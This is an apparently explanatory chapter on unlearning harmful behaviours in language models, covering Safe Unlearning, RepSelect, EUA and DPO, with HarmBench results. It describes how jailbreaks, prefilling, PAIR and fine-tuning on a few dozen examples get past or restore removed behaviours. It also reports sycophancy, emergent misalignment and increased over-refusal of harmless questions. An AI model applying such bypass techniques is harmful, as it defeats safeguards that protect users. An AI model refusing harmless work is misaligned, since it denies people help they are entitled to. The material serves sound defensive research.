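Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose a habit. Suppose the company's chatbot insults some of the people who ask it for help. Removing facts won't cure this, because an insult needs no special knowledge. The unlearning target is a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way to many different prompts, and researchers specify it with prompts paired with unwanted responses. Success means bringing the average rate of harmful responses close to zero:

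$$H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\Pr_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(y\text{ is harmful}\big)\Big]$$

Here Q is the distribution of prompts that users send, and y is the model's response to a prompt x. Someone has to choose Q and decide which responses count as harmful.

| | Fact | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ruth works at St Anne's | The chatbot insults people who ask for help |
| Forget example | A question about Ruth's job, with "St Anne's" | "I failed my driving test", with "You're too stupid to drive" |
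| Other responses that must go | Those that reveal the hospital | Countless insults with hardly a word in common |
| Useful retain example | A question about another nurse's job | The same prompt with a kind response |
| Retrained reference | A model trained without the texts that state the fact | Hard to define, because insults appear throughout the training data, including in novels worth keeping |

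### Forget sets made of unwanted responses

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) describe an early version of this approach in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They propose collecting forget examples from user reports and from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. The prompts don't have to come from the training data, or the responses from the model. They aim to move the model's responses far from the unwanted ones, and explicitly give up the goal of matching a retrained model.

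Their objective has three parts. The first uses gradient ascent on the response's tokens alone to lower the probability of the unwanted response. The second trains the model to answer harmful prompts with random responses taken from unrelated questions. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

Before unlearning, a moderation model flagged 54% of Llama-2-7B's responses to the training prompts and 51.5% of its responses to unseen harmful prompts. Unlearning with the full objective reduced these rates to 1% and 3%. Most of the new responses were whitespace or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accept this as the best possible result when the developer has no examples of good answers.

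A high forget loss was a poor sign of success. In a trial with plain gradient ascent on a smaller model, the loss on the unwanted responses passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, by which point it also produced nonsense on ordinary questions. The loss measures the probability of particular responses, so it can rise even if the model replaces one insult with another.

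The harmful and ordinary prompts came from different datasets, so the model could also have learned to tell the datasets apart. Yao and colleagues warn of a related shortcut, in which the model's response depends on the format of the prompt. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) makes such shortcuts harder by pairing each forget example with a harmless counterpart that has the same prompt or surrounding context. It uses 371 pairs for responses about animal abuse and 250 for sycophancy, which means flattering users and endorsing whatever they say.

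A habit that a model rarely shows can also be hard to train against. Sondej and colleagues therefore bring it out first by briefly training a removable add-on to the model on the forget set. Leaving out this step reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% for the two habits and for facts about real people, but made no difference for hazardous knowledge.

### From a hundred harmful questions to unseen ones

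In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), each forget example consists of a harmful question, a harmful answer from an uncensored model, and a refusal written by GPT-4o. The paper's method, Safe Unlearning, lowers the probability of the harmful answer with the NPO loss and raises the probability of the refusal. It also trains on 1,000 ordinary dialogues to keep the model useful.

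They trained on a random 100 of the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and tested on the other 100. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but the tests did. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the test requests. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer under handwritten jailbreaks, PAIR (an automated attack that keeps revising the prompt) and prefilling (in which the attacker writes the start of the answer). Perplexity is measured on sample harmful answers. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused.

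| Training | Handwritten | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8 | 80 | 87 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Refusals only | 54.3 | 69 | 88 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 | 11.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 | 29.6 |

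Circuit Breaker redirects the model's activations on harmful answers, as RR does. After Safe Unlearning, the three attacks succeeded 0.1%, 14% and 0% of the time on the training questions, and the method worked almost as well on the unseen questions. The attack success rates for the undefended model may be inflated, because it had also trained on the ordinary dialogues, which can weaken a model's existing safeguards.

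Zhang and colleagues suggest that unlearning carries over to questions outside the training set because harmful answers resemble one another inside the model. In a plot of the model's activations, harmful answers to different questions form a cluster separate from harmless answers. They also share opening phrases and steps, such as using a false identity. After unlearning, the probability of "criminal" in an answer about a crime absent from the training set fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The word "Here" at the start of an answer about business etiquette kept a probability of 0.93, so the model hadn't stopped using that opening in general. Losing the opening phrases can't be the whole explanation, because prefilling attacks still failed even though they supply an opening phrase.

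Clusters in a plot don't show what causes the effect, and the main experiment doesn't test the title's example of training on theft and forgetting bomb-making. Its 100 training questions cover many kinds of harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a stronger test. For each parameter w, they averaged the score

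$$I(w)=w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where ℓ is the model's loss on a harmful answer. A strongly negative score means that setting w to zero should make the harmful answers less likely. They set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This affected only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

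Parameters identified using one type of harmful request also contributed to other types of harm. Removing the parameters identified from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that fit both the training and test categories. *EVA* (2026) also reports that editing a model on one HarmBench category protects against others.

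*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model to stop refusing in one domain could weaken its safeguards in others. The damage was larger where the domains overlapped more in the model's representations. Adding retain data from the affected domains largely restored the safeguards.

### Where the carry-over stops

PAIR still succeeded on 15% of the unseen questions after Safe Unlearning. Many of the failures were requests for persuasive falsehoods, such as an article that minimises a genocide. False arguments can vary much more than instructions for building a particular device, which have to include certain steps. In a test with 240 questions across 16 types of risk, Zhang and colleagues also found weaknesses on subtle harm, such as a request to sort profiles by nationality, and on content whose harmfulness depends on intent or policy, such as how to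 build a chemical sprayer.

Unlearning can also miss harmful requests that are disguised. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that jailbreaks move a harmful prompt's representation towards those of ordinary prompts, out of the region that conventional unlearning targets. Its method specifies what the model should keep, such as medical knowledge, and removes the rest. This catches more disguised prompts but lowers performance on most other tasks.

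Different kinds of bad behaviour don't always share a mechanism. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Orgad and colleagues removed the parameters for harmful answers, but this didn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that this kind of misbehaviour spreads more readily between topics than between tasks. If unlearning follows the same pattern, a forget set about insults should vary the tasks users give the chatbot more than the topics.

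Unlearning a harmful behaviour has to carry over to every harmful request without affecting harmless ones, but it can affect those too. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 29.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%. The increase was smaller for Mistral, the other model tested, from 2.8% to 7.2%.

### Knowledge, readiness and recognition

A model that stops giving harmful answers may have lost the knowledge behind them, its tendency to give them, or its ability to recognise the request. For insults, unlearning should target only the tendency, because the knowledge is ordinary vocabulary and a model needs to recognise insults to moderate a forum.

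Zhang and colleagues describe their target as harmful knowledge, but some of their evidence suggests that the knowledge remains. After unlearning, the model stopped advising people to hide their location with a VPN when downloading pirated files. When asked about legal uses of a VPN, however, it still explained that a VPN masks the user's address. Across 100 harmless questions related to the forgotten material, it gave detailed and useful answers 97% of the time. The model seems to have kept the fact about VPNs but lost the tendency to offer it in harmful answers.

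Orgad and colleagues tested the three possibilities more directly. After they removed the parameters for harmful answers, their models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. Disabling refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. When parameters had been removed, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored that ability, so much of the knowledge must have survived, though some of the restored answers looked like instructions but had no usable content. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found that detecting harm and writing a refusal use nearly unrelated directions in a multilingual model's activations. The model can therefore recognise harm about equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

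In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way. A method that removes a behaviour with little damage to other abilities may therefore do much more damage when the target is a fact.

Harmful behaviour that is easy to suppress can also be easy to restore. Sondej and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, older methods suppressed responses about animal abuse roughly as well as their own method did, but fine-tuning on similar examples fully reversed the older methods' effect. Their method, RepSelect, avoids the most common directions in the update, much as CIR does, because fine-tuning restores those directions. Across five datasets and three models, the reduction in unwanted responses that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best older method. Ten examples of animal abuse were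 enough for more than half of the maximum benefit, and 90 were enough for nearly all of it.

For animal abuse, however, the drop that remained was only 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that over a 50-token response this compounds to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1% of the original probability. But that figure is for one particular response, and other abusive responses may take its place, as in Yao and colleagues' trial. It is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would be abusive.

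### Erasure and refusal as training targets

Erasure methods train a model against harmful answers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that these methods lower the probability of listed answers without controlling what replaces them, which can lead to gibberish or invented facts. Refusal methods, which train the model to decline, give readable answers but only suppress the knowledge.

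Their method, EUA (energy-based unlearning alignment), tries to remove the model's preference for any particular answer. If z_v is the model's raw score for token v, the *free energy* at that point in the text is

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

where T is a constant. Suppose that T is 1 and there are only three possible tokens. If the correct one scores 10 and the others 2 and 1, the energy is about −10. Gradient ascent might swap the first two scores. The correct token's probability falls to 0.0003, but the energy is still −10, because the model is now confident in a wrong answer. If all three tokens score 1, the energy rises to −2.1 and the model has no preference.

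EUA trains the energy to be high on forget examples and low on retain examples. It takes the two limits from the original model's scores, using the lower half of the vocabulary for forget examples and the upper half for retain examples. After training, EUA averages the highest energies in each answer the model gives, and replaces the answer with a prepared refusal if the average exceeds a threshold.

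Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Subtracting 8 from all three original scores raises the energy to −2 but leaves every probability unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the energy loss, and trigger the refusal, without forgetting anything. The results suggest that EUA does more than shift the scores, since accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 52.6%.

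The next table gives scores out of 10 after unlearning 20 TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged the quality of the answers to forgotten questions.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| EUA | 9.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

The prepared refusals probably account for much of EUA's lead in answer quality. The threshold identified every forgotten question, with or without a jailbreak. But anyone with the weights can switch it off, leaving only the erasure as protection. Yang and colleagues tested facts, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, so we don't know whether one energy threshold could separate insults from kind answers to the same prompt.

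### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

Even if a model completely forgets the listed answers, it might keep a dangerous capability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a capability arises from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten a software exploit may be able to rebuild it from basic programming concepts, and one that has forgotten a chemical synthesis may find another route using ordinary chemistry.

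Deep unlearning can prevent a model from inferring a single fact, but a capability also depends on general reasoning, which the developer has to keep. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, add that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. They conclude that even exact unlearning needs content filters as well.

The usual reply is that unlearning is still worthwhile if it makes misuse harder. If a user needs five steps to rebuild an unlearned procedure and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 17% of the time. The longer conversation also gives the company more chances to notice the attempt. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be one part of a broader safety framework, which is consistent with this reply, but they report no experiment measuring how often models rebuild what was removed.

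The reply gets weaker as models improve. At 95% accuracy per step, the same attempt succeeds 77% of the time. Erasure can also hurt defenders, because a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to spot it or avoid it in its own code. The argument that erasure makes misuse harder is therefore strongest when the company hosts and monitors the model and the attackers have little expertise. It is weaker for a model with public weights, which an expert can retrain with a few dozen examples.

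Recombination matters less for a habit like insulting users. Any fluent model can construct an insult, so nobody expects unlearning to make that impossible. The aim is to stop the model from insulting users unprompted. A person who deliberately rebuilds the behaviour does little harm to anyone else.

### Behavioural unlearning and ordinary safety training

Ordinary safety training also tries to stop harmful answers. The standard methods are supervised training on refusals, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards answers that people prefer, and DPO (direct preference optimization). Yao and colleagues distinguish unlearning from RLHF because unlearning needs only bad examples, and they report better results in 2% of the computing time. Safe Unlearning can't be distinguished from DPO by its data, because both use the same questions, refusals and harmful answers.

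The name of the algorithm doesn't settle the matter either. Let Δ_s be the change in the log-probability of the safe answer since the start of training, and Δ_h the change for the harmful answer. For each example, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_s-\Delta_h)\big)$$

With σ as the sigmoid, as in ATWU's token weights, the loss falls to about 0.05 when β(Δ_s − Δ_h) reaches 3. Suppose the refusal starts with a log-probability of −5, which can rise by at most 5. If β is 1, the required gap is 3, and the model can reach it just by making the refusal more likely. If β is 0.1, the required gap is 30, so the log-probability of the harmful answer has to fall by at least 25, which makes that answer about 70 billion times less likely.

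The HarmBench results show the same pattern. With a large β, DPO barely changed the perplexity of harmful answers, and many jailbreaks still worked. With a small β, its results were close to those of Safe Unlearning, and Zhang and colleagues say that DPO then counts as an unlearning method. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning gives more precise control and stronger protection than DPO, but such a comparison can depend heavily on β.

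Unlearning can be distinguished more usefully from refusal training by what happens when an attacker gets past the refusal. If prefilling the start of the response brings back the harmful answer, the training has taught the model to refuse, and calling it unlearning adds nothing. If harmful answers remain unlikely, the method has changed something that refusal training alone leaves in place. Resistance to fine-tuning is a stricter test, which most older methods fail whether the target is behaviour or knowledge.

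Unlearning a behaviour may also depend on earlier safety training. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from other abilities much better in models that had already been safety-trained. Among successive OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, only those from the DPO stage onwards kept this separation without the help of refusals. A developer who wants to unlearn a harmful behaviour may therefore get better results by doing ordinary safety training first.
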